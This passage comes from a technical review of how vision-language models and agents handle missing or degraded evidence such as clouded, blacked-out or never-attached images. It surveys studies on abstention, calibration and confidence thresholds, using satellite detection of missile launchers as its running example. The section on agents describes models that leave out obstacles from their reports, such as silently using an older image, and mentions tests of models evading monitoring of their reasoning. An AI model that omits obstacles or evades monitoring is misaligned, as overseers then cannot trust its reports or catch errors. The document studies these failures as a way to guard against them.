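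With two thirds of the frames missing, the model's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points and its mean confidence by about 3. Ortiz concludes from the small change in confidence that the model's confidence does not follow its evidence. This is harsher than the figures justify, since accuracy barely changed either. As Ortiz acknowledges, neighbouring frames often show the same thing, so losing two thirds of the frames doesn't mean losing two thirds of the useful information. The model also used only a few round scores, such as 0.7 and 0.9, so the median confidence could easily stay the same while the mean fell.

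The threshold also kept the error rate at about 9% with 6 frames, because more answers fell below it, as they should when evidence is poorer. The model was overconfident by about 5 points with 18 frames and about 6 points with 6 frames.

The averages hide a problem with questions about what the video contained. For these, the answer rate at the 0.71 threshold stayed at 81%, while the error rate rose from about 7% to 14%. For the other two types of question, the model answered far fewer and got a larger share of them right. The groups are small, and the rise was from 6 errors to 11. Still, an overseer who watched only the answer rate for questions about video content would have had no warning that the answers were getting worse.

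Scores computed from the model's probabilities for each option changed even less when evidence was missing. Ortiz tested these scores separately, with a simpler prompt. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average score fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. Developers who switch to computed scores because they seem more objective than the model's stated confidence may therefore get a worse guide to missing evidence.

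The error rate also depended on the type of damage. Heavy image compression raised it by less than 1 point, so a developer who tested only compressed images would have learned little about how the model handles missing frames.

### Hidden objects and misleading views

Hiding an object usually matters when the question is about that object, though a missing frame may not. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built virtual rooms and placed furniture between the camera and a chosen object, leaving less than 5% of it visible in the hardest cases. They then asked models about the object's size or its position relative to other things in the room. They told the models to choose the option "Cannot determine" if the image lacked sufficient evidence.

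The table gives results for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | Abstentions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 64% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 8% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 21% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 51% | 62% |

Researchers call the third column the recall of abstention and the fourth its precision. No model exceeded 55% on both. About 22% of the questions were unanswerable, so abstaining at random would give a precision of about 22%. All eight models had higher precision than that, so their abstentions had some connection to the evidence.

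Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance of the five models. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 220 would be unanswerable. The model would abstain on 113 of those and answer the other 107. It would also abstain on about 70 questions that it could have answered from the image.

The newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, abstained on three times as many unanswerable questions as GPT-5.4. But it also got the fewest answerable questions right, and more than half of its abstentions were unnecessary, so it was more cautious overall but no better at judging when to abstain.

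The models did well when Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether the object was visible, yet some still chose a definite answer about the size or position of a hidden object. At the cloudy site, a system like this might correctly report that cloud hides 60% of the ground and then answer "no launcher" for the whole site.

In a second set of tests, nothing was hidden, but the camera stood closer to one of two similar objects, so their apparent sizes did not match their real ones. When asked which object was larger, GPT-5.4 went by appearance in 61% of cases, answered correctly in 16% and abstained in 17%. Gemini 3 Flash went by appearance in 68% and abstained in 6%. A correct answer was as acceptable as abstaining here, since a careful viewer can sometimes allow for distance.

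A misleading image can be worse than no image because it can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. On a sample of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 79% of the time with no image, but only 7% of the time with the misleading one. When the object was hidden instead, the model abstained about as often with the image as without it. A decoy launcher could mislead a model in the same way as the misleading images.

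Zhang and colleagues found the same fault with photographs of real objects, so it isn't limited to the computer-generated rooms, which could have made the task unusually hard. The photographs showed 35 pairs of objects, each pair from two positions. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself about which object was larger for 30 of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 23.

The study also tested whether models could choose a better view, as a system must when it requests another image. When GPT-5.4 was shown five views and asked which would settle the question of size, it chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. In another test, it saw only the misleading view at first, and succeeded 29% of the time, either by giving the true answer or by abstaining and then choosing the useful view. GPT-5.4 was therefore fairly good at choosing a second image when prompted, but much worse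 at recognising that it needed one.

Adding the second view raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of true answers from 25% to 51%. Adding a map of estimated distances to the original view raised it only to 33% and made the model rely on appearance more often. For a system with a poor image, a new image may be more useful than further processing of the old one.

### Blacked-out images

Among these tests, the closest match to a cloudy satellite image is in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers covered parts of everyday photographs in black and asked seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, whether each photograph contained a particular object.

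The models were right 94–98% of the time with the full photograph, 76–81% with three quarters of it blacked out, and 50–57%, which is close to guessing, with no image at all. So the models used the image, and the remaining quarter was often enough for them to answer correctly.

One reason is that the surroundings are evidence about what is hidden. If a photograph shows a baseball player whose hands are blacked out, there is probably a glove somewhere in the scene. An analyst reasons the same way when inferring from support vehicles that a launcher is probably nearby. The inference may be sound, but a plain "yes" presents it as an observation.

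Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object in question. The models still answered "yes" in 67–94% of cases, although the shape of the blacked-out area may have revealed what the object was. When a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings, the rate was 44–84%. These answers could still be considered correct, because the object was there before the researchers covered it.

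In a further test, the researchers used another AI model to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the right answer was "no". The six models tested this way still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases. These errors are harder to excuse because the image contradicted what the surroundings suggested, and the models often answered according to the surroundings. A system that does the same might report a launcher at a known missile base because launchers are usually there, even when the image shows a fuel truck instead.

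As Lan and colleagues removed evidence, the probability the models gave to "yes" relative to "no" fell, but often not by enough to change the answer. A developer who records only the answer misses this change.

The researchers also offered "unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often five of the models chose it.

| Model | Full image | 75% black | Heavy noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
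| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo 7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other two models chose "unknown" in at most 3% of cases under any condition.

Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 3 12B look cautious if judged only on heavily noisy images. Some of that caution was appropriate, because noise reduced their accuracy on the original yes/no questions to 60% and 54%, well below their accuracy with three quarters of the image black. But with no image, their accuracy was no better than 50% and 57%, and they never chose "unknown". They seem to have responded to how noisy images look rather than to the loss of information. A developer who tested either model only on noisy images would expect it to abstain when thick cloud blocks the view, but it probably would not.

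All seven models are small compared with the leading commercial ones. They are still relevant to imagery work, because an organisation that can't send its images to an outside company may run an open model on its own computers.

### Images that were never supplied

Larger commercial models also have trouble with missing images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without images to 2025 models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A typical question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray".

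When asked about an image that did not exist, the models on average described it over 60% of the time without mentioning that it was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro gave a specific Texas plate when asked for the number plate in a photograph. It also gave a count of 98 people in a crowd and described Central America when asked about a satellite view. GPT-5, which was itself one of the tested models, judged whether each reply admitted that the image was missing.

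Asadi and colleagues found that models did worse when told to base their statements on the visual evidence, with most describing missing images 90–100% of the time. The instruction probably implied that there was an image to describe. The companies' chat apps did better than direct connections to the models, but this advantage disappeared when the message included the words "Number of attachments: 1". Automated systems may add a line like that to every request, even when the upload has failed.

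If a system handles 10,000 sites and 100 of the images fail to attach, a model that describes missing images 60% of the time would describe 60 images it never received. If all 60 descriptions were of empty ground and each site had a 30% chance of having a launcher, about 18 launchers would go unreported. The wording of these 60 reports would not distinguish them from the 9,900 based on images the system did receive.

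Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall and included heart attacks and skin cancer. When an image is missing, a model that reads satellite images might similarly invent launchers rather than empty ground, since people are more likely to ask about a site where they suspect one. Its developers would have to test for this, because the medical result doesn't show which way a different system would err.

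Models can also answer many image questions correctly without seeing the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures or video frames from six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a university-level test, GPT-5.1 got 76% of the questions right with images and 48% without them. Most of the questions either had enough clues in their wording or resembled questions in the models' training data.

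A high score on an image benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will read a cloudy image correctly. Asadi and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with the images removed. If a launcher system produces nearly the same reports without its images, it is relying on something else, such as the site's name.

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without their images in two ways. In one, they asked as if the image were there. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. The model usually did worse when told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

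They suggest that a model relies cautiously on what the question reveals when it treats its answer as a guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image exists. They inferred this from the scores and did not look inside the model. Familiarity with the questions may be part of the explanation, because naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, though that result came from one model. It doesn't mean that inventing an image is a good way to estimate, because the hidden patterns that help on a public benchmark would not exist for a new satellite image.

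How often a model abstains when the image is missing depends on how the question is asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 79% of the size questions without an image when Zhang and colleagues offered "Cannot determine" and explained when to choose it. The open models almost never chose a similar option. Results from one combination of prompt and model may not hold for another, so developers need to test the combination they plan to use.

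### Questions with missing information

The same problems occur with text. A report might state that six vehicles left a depot, and an analyst might ask how many launchers reached the site. The report doesn't contain the answer, but a model could easily answer "six" by mistake.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 language models on questions that included some with missing details or false premises. Training models to reason step by step usually improves their answers to hard problems, but it made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training emphasises. Developers may have changed their training since the benchmark was published.

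In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning models fail to abstain on unanswerable problems, such as mathematics questions that lack a necessary condition. For example, a question might ask how far a train travels in three hours without giving its speed. They found that the models could recognise the flaw but often failed to abstain.

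This resembles the hidden furniture case, where models could detect that an object was out of sight but answered anyway. Because the models could detect the gap in both cases, better vision or more knowledge would not necessarily help. Training may be part of the problem, since practice mainly on problems with answers does little to teach a model when to abstain, particularly if the scoring rewards guessing.

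### Agents that meet obstacles

An agent, which carries out a task over many steps, has more options than a model that answers a single question. It can look for a missing file, ask for it, or work on something else in the meantime. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model, released in September 2026, that fills routine gaps from context and asks questions "when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can continue with unrelated work while it waits for a reply. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

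This is close to the rule in the last section that new evidence is worth requesting when it could change a decision. For example, an agent preparing a report on 20 sites with one image missing could ask for the image, finish the other 19 sites and leave the last one open. Delaying the whole report would be wrong, and inventing an entry for the missing site would be worse.

OpenAI gives examples of the model asking but doesn't measure how often it asks when it should. On a related problem, OpenAI reports that in one evaluation GPT-6 Astra was about a third as likely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misrepresent what it could do. An agent that detects that it can't open a file is better able to ask for another copy, but the evaluation doesn't show that it will.

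Newer models are not always better at disclosing obstacles such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two successors to GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as it did on most of the company's alignment tests. But in two tests, the successors more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Developers who run the models in other software may have to write similar instructions and check that they work.

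OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The word "deception" suggests intent, but a model could also leave out an obstacle because it dropped the detail while summarising a long task. Either way, if the agent could not open this morning's image and used last week's without saying so, the person reading its report will take an old finding for a new one.

The model's written reasoning may mention the missing file, which could help overseers catch such omissions, but this reasoning may become harder to monitor. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning more difficult to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. GPT-6 Astra still appeared to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require. A log of the files the agent opened is safer evidence because the software writes it, not the model.

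### Three different failures

A wrong or overconfident report about the cloudy site could come from any of three failures:

- **Not noticing the gap.** The system treats the visible 40% as the whole site, or describes an image that never arrived.
- **Noticing but answering anyway.** The system can report that cloud hides 60% of the ground, but it still answers "no launcher".
- **Noticing but not reporting it.** The system finds that today's image won't open, uses an older one and leaves this out of its report.

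"Noticing" here means only that the system's output or actions show that it detected the gap. The studies don't establish what, if anything, a model is aware of. They also can't always separate the failures, because different failures can produce the same reply. For example, a model that describes a missing image may have failed to detect that nothing was attached, or it may have detected this and still followed the prompt's suggestion that an image existed.

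Developers can better tell whether a system fails to detect missing evidence, or detects it and answers anyway, by asking about the evidence and the conclusion in separate requests. For example, they might give the system 100 cloudy images and ask how much of each site is visible, then ask separately whether each site contains a launcher. If the system often misjudges visibility, it is not detecting the gap. If it judges visibility correctly but still answers "no launcher" for the whole site, it is detecting the gap and answering anyway. To test whether an agent reports the gaps it detects, developers can remove a file it needs, confirm from the log that it tried to open the file, and check whether its final report mentions the problem.

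Each of these failures needs a different repair. If a system doesn't detect missing images, ordinary software can check that the files have arrived and measure cloud cover before the model runs. Those checks do little for a model that already detects the cloud but answers anyway. It needs a threshold for abstaining or different training. These repairs don't help when an agent leaves obstacles out of its report, but a required field for gaps might, provided that software checks the entry against the log.

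An unreported gap in the evidence can be the hardest kind for an overseer to find, because the estimate may still look reasonable. Suppose an agent can't open this morning's clear image and falls back on yesterday's cloudy one. It reports a 22% chance of a launcher and gives cloud as the reason for its low confidence. Both statements fit the cloudy image, so an overseer has no reason to object. But someone could have fixed the clear image's file in minutes if the agent had reported that it wouldn't open.

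## Making a system's confidence follow its evidence

To make a system's confidence follow its evidence, a builder can start with ordinary software that inspects the evidence, then add tests of the model's answers, and retrain the model only if those steps are not enough. Most of these methods make the system abstain more often. Their main drawback is that some of the extra abstentions replace answers that would have been right.

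### Checking the evidence before the model runs

Before the model receives a request, software can confirm that the image file arrived, that it opens, and that its date and coordinates match the site. In the last section's example, a model described 60 of 100 images that had failed to attach. This check would stop all 60 descriptions without causing any needless abstentions, because there were no images to read. It would still pass an intact file that shows only cloud, so the software also has to measure image quality and how much of the site is visible.

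A single quality score is not enough, because models cope with some kinds of damage much better than others. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes tests of two small models on photographs with six kinds of damage. One of them, Qwen2-VL, got 99% of clean images right and at least 87% under compression, blur, glare, tilt or resampling at every severity tested. Severe low light cut its accuracy to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A system that treated all six kinds of damage alike would abstain needlessly on blurred images or answer too readily on dark ones.

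Once the software has measured the image, it can cap the confidence score. The builder first runs the system on images where the truth is known, groups them by condition, and records how often each answer was right in each group. Suppose the answer "no launcher" was right at 78 of 100 test sites with about 60% cloud. If the model later gives that answer a score of 0.95 at a similar site, the software lowers the score to 0.78. A cautious builder might use 0.70, because a system that is right only 70% of the time could get 78 out of 100 by luck.

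Each answer needs its own cap on confidence. Cloud weakens the evidence for "no launcher", but it doesn't weaken a sighting on clear ground. The reliability of a sighting depends on the false alarm rate. With the false alarm rates used earlier, the cap on "launcher" would be about 0.76 in normal conditions and 0.44 in haze.

Ortiz proposes a more general limit, under which a confidence score p should satisfy p ≤ ζ(e) + ε. Here e is the evidence, ζ(e) is how predictable the answer is for an ideal predictor with that evidence, and ε is a small allowance. Nobody can observe ζ(e) directly, so a system would have to use a cautious estimate of it. The system's own test record is a practical choice, since no system can be right more often in the long run than its evidence allows. Ortiz did not estimate or enforce the limit, and nobody appears to have built a system that does so since.

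*MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark of damaged medical images, measures the gap between models' confidence and their accuracy as image quality falls. A builder could use the same design to set caps for satellite images, but the figures would have to come from the builder's own system. In another test of a small Qwen2-VL model, accuracy under severe low light was 60%, not 22%.

Confidence caps do not help with a kind of damage that the builder never tested. When the software encounters such damage, it should send the case to a person instead of applying the nearest cap it has. Caps can also make the system withhold many correct answers. With a cap of 0.78 and an answer threshold of 0.90, the system abstains at every site with 60% cloud. For every 100 such sites, it avoids 22 wrong answers and withholds 78 right ones, although it can still report the 22% chance of a launcher.

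Poor images sometimes justify a lower threshold instead. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that object detectors in self-driving cars use a lower threshold when image quality falls, so that they miss fewer pedestrians. This makes sense because braking for a shadow is usually better than hitting someone. A launcher-detection system could likewise use a low threshold for "possible launcher, please check" and a high one for "no launcher".

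### Thresholds set on clean images

Builders often use good images to choose the confidence threshold for answering, then leave it unchanged when conditions get worse. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested this practice with 100 food photographs, four possible labels for each, and six kinds of damage at three levels. The models were the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, with parameters stored at a reduced precision of 4 bits to save memory. The confidence score was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Ferdous set each threshold so that the model answered 90% of the clean images.

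| Model | Images | Answer rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Clean | 90% | 0% |
| 7 billion | Severe low light | 39% | 0% |
| 7 billion | Severe glare | 44% | 0% |
| 2 billion | Clean | 90% | 2% |
| 2 billion | Severe low light | 48% | 6% |
| 2 billion | Severe glare | 65% | 12% |

The larger model's threshold remained safe but made it abstain too often. In severe low light, its best guess was right for 80 of the 100 images, but it answered only 39, so 41 of its 61 abstentions were needless. The smaller model's threshold allowed some wrong answers, probably in part because of compression. Compression lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy by less than 2 points, but it made the confidence score much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

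The scores the models stated in words were far less useful. For the larger model, a right answer had a higher computed score than a wrong one 98% of the time, but a higher stated score only 69% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ortiz found that computed scores responded even less than stated ones when video frames were missing. The type of damage may explain the difference, because darkness affects the whole picture, while missing frames leave the remaining ones sharp. Cloud over part of a site is more like missing frames, so the food results are weak evidence that computed scores would fall under partial cloud.

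Some confidence scores are useless at any threshold. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 55.6% of 2,000 questions about images, but its computed score was at least 0.9 for every answer. A builder should therefore check that scores differ between right and wrong answers before setting a threshold.

Builders can also correct the confidence scores. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw outputs by one number chosen on test images, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compares corrections for a model that classifies small images. On mildly damaged images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.7 percentage points with no correction and 13.9 with temperature scaling. An adaptive correction reduced it to 3.4,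 though the gap was still 9.5 points for one kind of blur. The system still needs a rule for when to abstain, and with a fixed threshold, lower scores will cause more abstentions.

### Scoring the evidence behind an answer

A model can be right for a bad reason, such as guessing "launcher" because the site is a missile base. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, require the model to show its evidence. The answering model zooms in on parts of the image, gives its reasoning and answers. A second, smaller model, the selector, then gives three scores:

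- correctness: how likely the answer is to be right
- localisation: whether the model zoomed in on the relevant part of the image
- coherence: whether that part supports the answer

The system adds these up, giving correctness the most weight, and abstains if the total is below a threshold. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on images with the relevant region already marked. A zoomed view counted as correct if it covered at least 75% of that region. Another AI model judged coherence and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

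The selector was trained on answers from one open model, then applied unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the share of questions the system could answer within a fixed error rate using this selector with the share using a similar selector that scored only correctness.

| Test | Error limit | Model | Correctness only | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in sharp photographs | 5% | o3 | 0% | 23% |
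| Small details in sharp photographs | 5% | Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 95% |
| Photographs taken by blind people | 20% | o3 | 0% | 12% |
| Photographs taken by blind people | 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 8% |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on under 6% of those questions anyway. The photographs taken by blind people are a harder test, since they are often blurred or badly framed. On 1,000 of them, o3 would answer about 469 questions correctly. With SIEVES and a 20% error limit, the system would answer 117 questions and get about 94 right, so it would withhold about 375 correct answers. The test doesn't compare clean and damaged versions of the same image, so it can't show how the selector's scores change as an image gets worse.

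A threshold chosen on one set of images also worked fairly well on others. Rodriguez and Rohrbach awarded 1 point for a right answer, deducted 2 for a wrong one and gave 0 for an abstention. With thresholds fixed in advance, o3 averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions with SIEVES and 6.6 with the correctness-only selector.

SIEVES works better for claims that something is present than for claims that it is absent. If the system reports a launcher, the selector can check whether the zoomed view shows one. If the system reports "no launcher" at the cloudy site, it can zoom in on clear, empty ground, and the view will appear to support the answer, even though the missing evidence is under the cloud. To catch this, a builder still needs a measurement of how much of the ground is visible.

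### Hiding the evidence to see whether the answer changes

Another test is to hide the relevant part of the image and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that part. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) had software find the object named in the question, blurred that region, and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. Zhang used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and "no" rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01; if "yes" falls to 0.60 and "no" rises to 0.40, it is about 0.23. Zhang called the model insensitive when the divergence was below 0.05.

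Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions fell below that line. Each model's image-processing component usually registered the blur. On 83 such questions, simple classifiers attached to that component distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72–79% of the time, but the model's top answer changed in only 2–11% of cases.

Zhang gives six examples that three models all answered wrongly with confidence above 0.99, including denying that a visible object was there. A confidence threshold would have accepted all six answers. Blurring the relevant image region barely changed the models' probabilities, so a blurring test would have flagged them.

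Zhang also found that the blurring test alone was the best predictor of errors in only one of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The model's ordinary confidence score was best in 10, and a combination of signals that included the test was best in seven. The relationship between blurring's effect and errors can also reverse. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on the fifth of questions least affected by blurring and zero on the fifth most affected. On another, the rates were 15% and 25%, respectively. Builders therefore have to check the direction of this relationship for each model and task.

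Even where the test works, using it to decide when to abstain could lead to many needless abstentions. If Qwen3-VL had abstained on that least sensitive fifth in the first benchmark, about nine in ten of its abstentions would have been needless. The test is better suited to choosing which answers a person should check.

Zhang blurred the images to probe the models, but did not test how well the measure works on images that are already poor. The method could fail on those images because when the software can't find the object, it blurs the whole image instead, which almost always changes the probabilities. A hazy image could therefore pass the test because the launcher is too hard for the software to find.

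### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never costs anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence score q with each answer and subtract a penalty for a bad score:

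reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose "no launcher" has a 78% chance of being right. The model's average reward is about 0.61 if it outputs a confidence of 0.78, 0.56 if it outputs 1.00, and 0.53 if it outputs 0.50. Damani and colleagues proved that the average reward is always highest when the confidence matches the chance of being right. They also proved that the model can't increase its average reward by choosing an answer that is probably wrong and giving it a confidence near zero.

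The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 questions that each needed facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs so that the model practised with missing evidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy fell by only about 1 point. On six other sets of questions, the new reward reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21. This is a large improvement, but a system whose confidence is off by 21 points on average still needs a cap. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

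This training used only missing text, but a builder could do the same for satellite images by covering different shares of each site with artificial cloud. Ortiz suggests a similar approach that also trains the model to lower its confidence as the evidence gets poorer. The method doesn't itself cause needless abstentions, because the model still answers every question and a separate threshold determines which answers are withheld.

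Penalising wrong answers directly is simpler but harder to control. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small language model trained this way on mathematics problems did not follow Chow's rule. With penalties below a critical level, it abstained on only 1–3% of problems and answered most of the problems where its chance of being right was below the answer threshold. At four times the critical level, answering was the better choice whenever the chance of success was above 90%, but the model abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

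### Judging whether a question can be answered

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Judge-Then-Solve, a method for training reasoning models to abstain when they detect missing information. The model checks what information it has, labels the question answerable or unanswerable, and stops immediately if it is unanswerable. It learns this format from about 1,100 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for choosing correctly and for acting on its own label.

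The table compares two original models with the same models after a simple instruction to check for missing information, and after the full training.

| Model | Version | Abstained on incomplete questions | Answered complete questions | Right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Original | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Instruction only | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
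| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | Original | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | Instruction only | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often information is missing. If 100 of 1,000 questions were incomplete, the trained DeepSeek model would abstain on about 88 of them, but also on about 68 of the 900 complete ones. With the instruction and no training, DeepSeek would abstain on about 53 incomplete questions and 4 complete ones. For Qwen3, the instruction achieved most of the gain, so a builder should try it before paying for training.

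After training, both models abstained on over 99% of the questions they recognised as incomplete. But Qwen3 still failed to recognise about 27% of the incomplete questions, so it couldn't abstain on those for being incomplete. Gu and colleagues tested the method only on text. It might also help image models that report an object as hidden and then describe its size anyway, but it would do little for a model that doesn't detect that the object is hidden.

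*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small language model to abstain and then identify the missing information or request it. For the cloudy site, that output could supply the last field of the gap record, which describes what would fill the gap.

### Steering a model towards abstention

Builders with access to a model's internal workings can change its behaviour without retraining it. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They look for abstention features, which are more active when the model correctly abstains, and answering features, which are more active when it correctly answers. While the model reads a new question, they strengthen a few abstention features and weaken a few answering features. They make a larger adjustment when the abstention features are already active, which limits needless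 abstentions.

They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, with a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions about images. Correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3% of unanswerable questions, while right answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5% of answerable ones. Instructing the model to abstain when unsure raised correct abstentions to 93.8% but cut right answers to 6.1%. A similar instruction had worked well for the reasoning models, so builders can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

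Steering worked best when the question did not fit the image. It worked less well when the right option was missing from the list, where a simple threshold on the model's own probabilities did better than steering. Hasanov and colleagues found their features using mismatched images, absent objects, false assumptions and missing options, but not blurred or clouded images, so it is unclear whether the same features would respond to cloud.

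### Statistical guarantees and their limits

Conformal risk control uses cases with known answers to choose a threshold that comes with a limit on errors. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that tests thresholds picked in advance. Suppose a builder has 200 sites where the truth is known and wants to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the system's answers will be wrong. The builder picks two possible thresholds, then counts the errors at each.

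| Threshold | Answers | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 9.9% |

The upper limit allows for chance in a small sample and for the builder trying two thresholds. The builder chooses the lowest threshold with an upper limit of 10% or less, which is 0.90. At 0.80, the observed error rate was below 10%, but 200 sites are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. Choosing 0.90 instead of 0.80 avoids 8 wrong answers but also withholds 42 right ones.

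The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the 200 calibration sites. Suppose those sites were mostly clear and the next month is cloudy. If the model's scores fall under cloud, the system abstains more and may stay within the limit. If the scores stay above 0.90, it answers "no launcher" at cloudy sites and is wrong about 22% of the time. The calculation doesn't reveal this because it didn't include those sites. Ortiz points out that even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies on average and not to any particular image.

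Calibrating separately for each level of cloud would help, but it requires a lot of data. For a single threshold, a builder needs at least 29 answers with no errors to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 10%, and at least 299 to be sure that it is below 1%. An organisation may not have 299 cloudy images of sites where someone later confirmed whether a launcher was there.

In their own tests, Xu and colleagues used 1,440 claims that an object was in a photograph, half of them true. To keep the error rate at 5%, the system had to abstain on 82% of the claims, including about two thirds of the true ones.

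They therefore added a third option, zooming in on parts of the image before deciding. Using the old threshold with the new scores broke the guarantee almost every time, because zooming in can also raise the scores of false claims. The guarantee held when they recalibrated using the new scores. In a test on model-written captions, with errors limited to 10%, the system could then keep 34% of the claims instead of 24%. The images were ordinary photographs that hadn't been deliberately damaged. Zooming in can reveal a small object, but it can't show what is under a cloud. A second satellite image might, but the system would need to be recalibrated for that step too.

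### Falling back to a less specific answer

Evidence that doesn't support "launcher" may still support "large vehicle". To choose between them, the builder arranges the labels from specific to general, and the software adds up the probabilities under each label. Suppose a model gives an object in a hazy image these probabilities: 0.55 for a launcher, 0.30 for a fuel tanker, 0.10 for another large vehicle and 0.05 for no vehicle. With an answer threshold of 0.90, "launcher" fails, but "large vehicle" passes at 0.95. Builders can combine this method with a statistical guarantee, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that limits errors by giving a more general answer or abstaining.

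The general label is safe only if its probability is also calibrated in poor conditions. If haze makes the model mistake shadows for vehicles, a "large vehicle" label with a probability of 0.95 may be right far less than 95% of the time. In Jeffrey's experiment, a more general label would have helped the Army interpreters when haze was the only flaw, but it would have been little better than a guess on small photographs with heavy haze.

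This method replaces some needless abstentions with answers that may be too vague to use, so the software should report the specific probabilities along with the general label. A commander who would move a convoy if there were a 25% chance of a launcher needs to know that the software estimates a 55% chance.

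## Scoring estimates and abstentions

Most of the methods in the last section avoid wrong answers but also withhold some right ones. Whether that makes a system better depends on how its testers score it. Suppose two systems examine the same 1,000 images. System A answers every time and gets 800 right. System B answers 600 times, gets 570 right and abstains on the other 400. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points.

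| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 800 | 570 |
| 1 | 600 | 540 |
| 3 | 200 | 480 |
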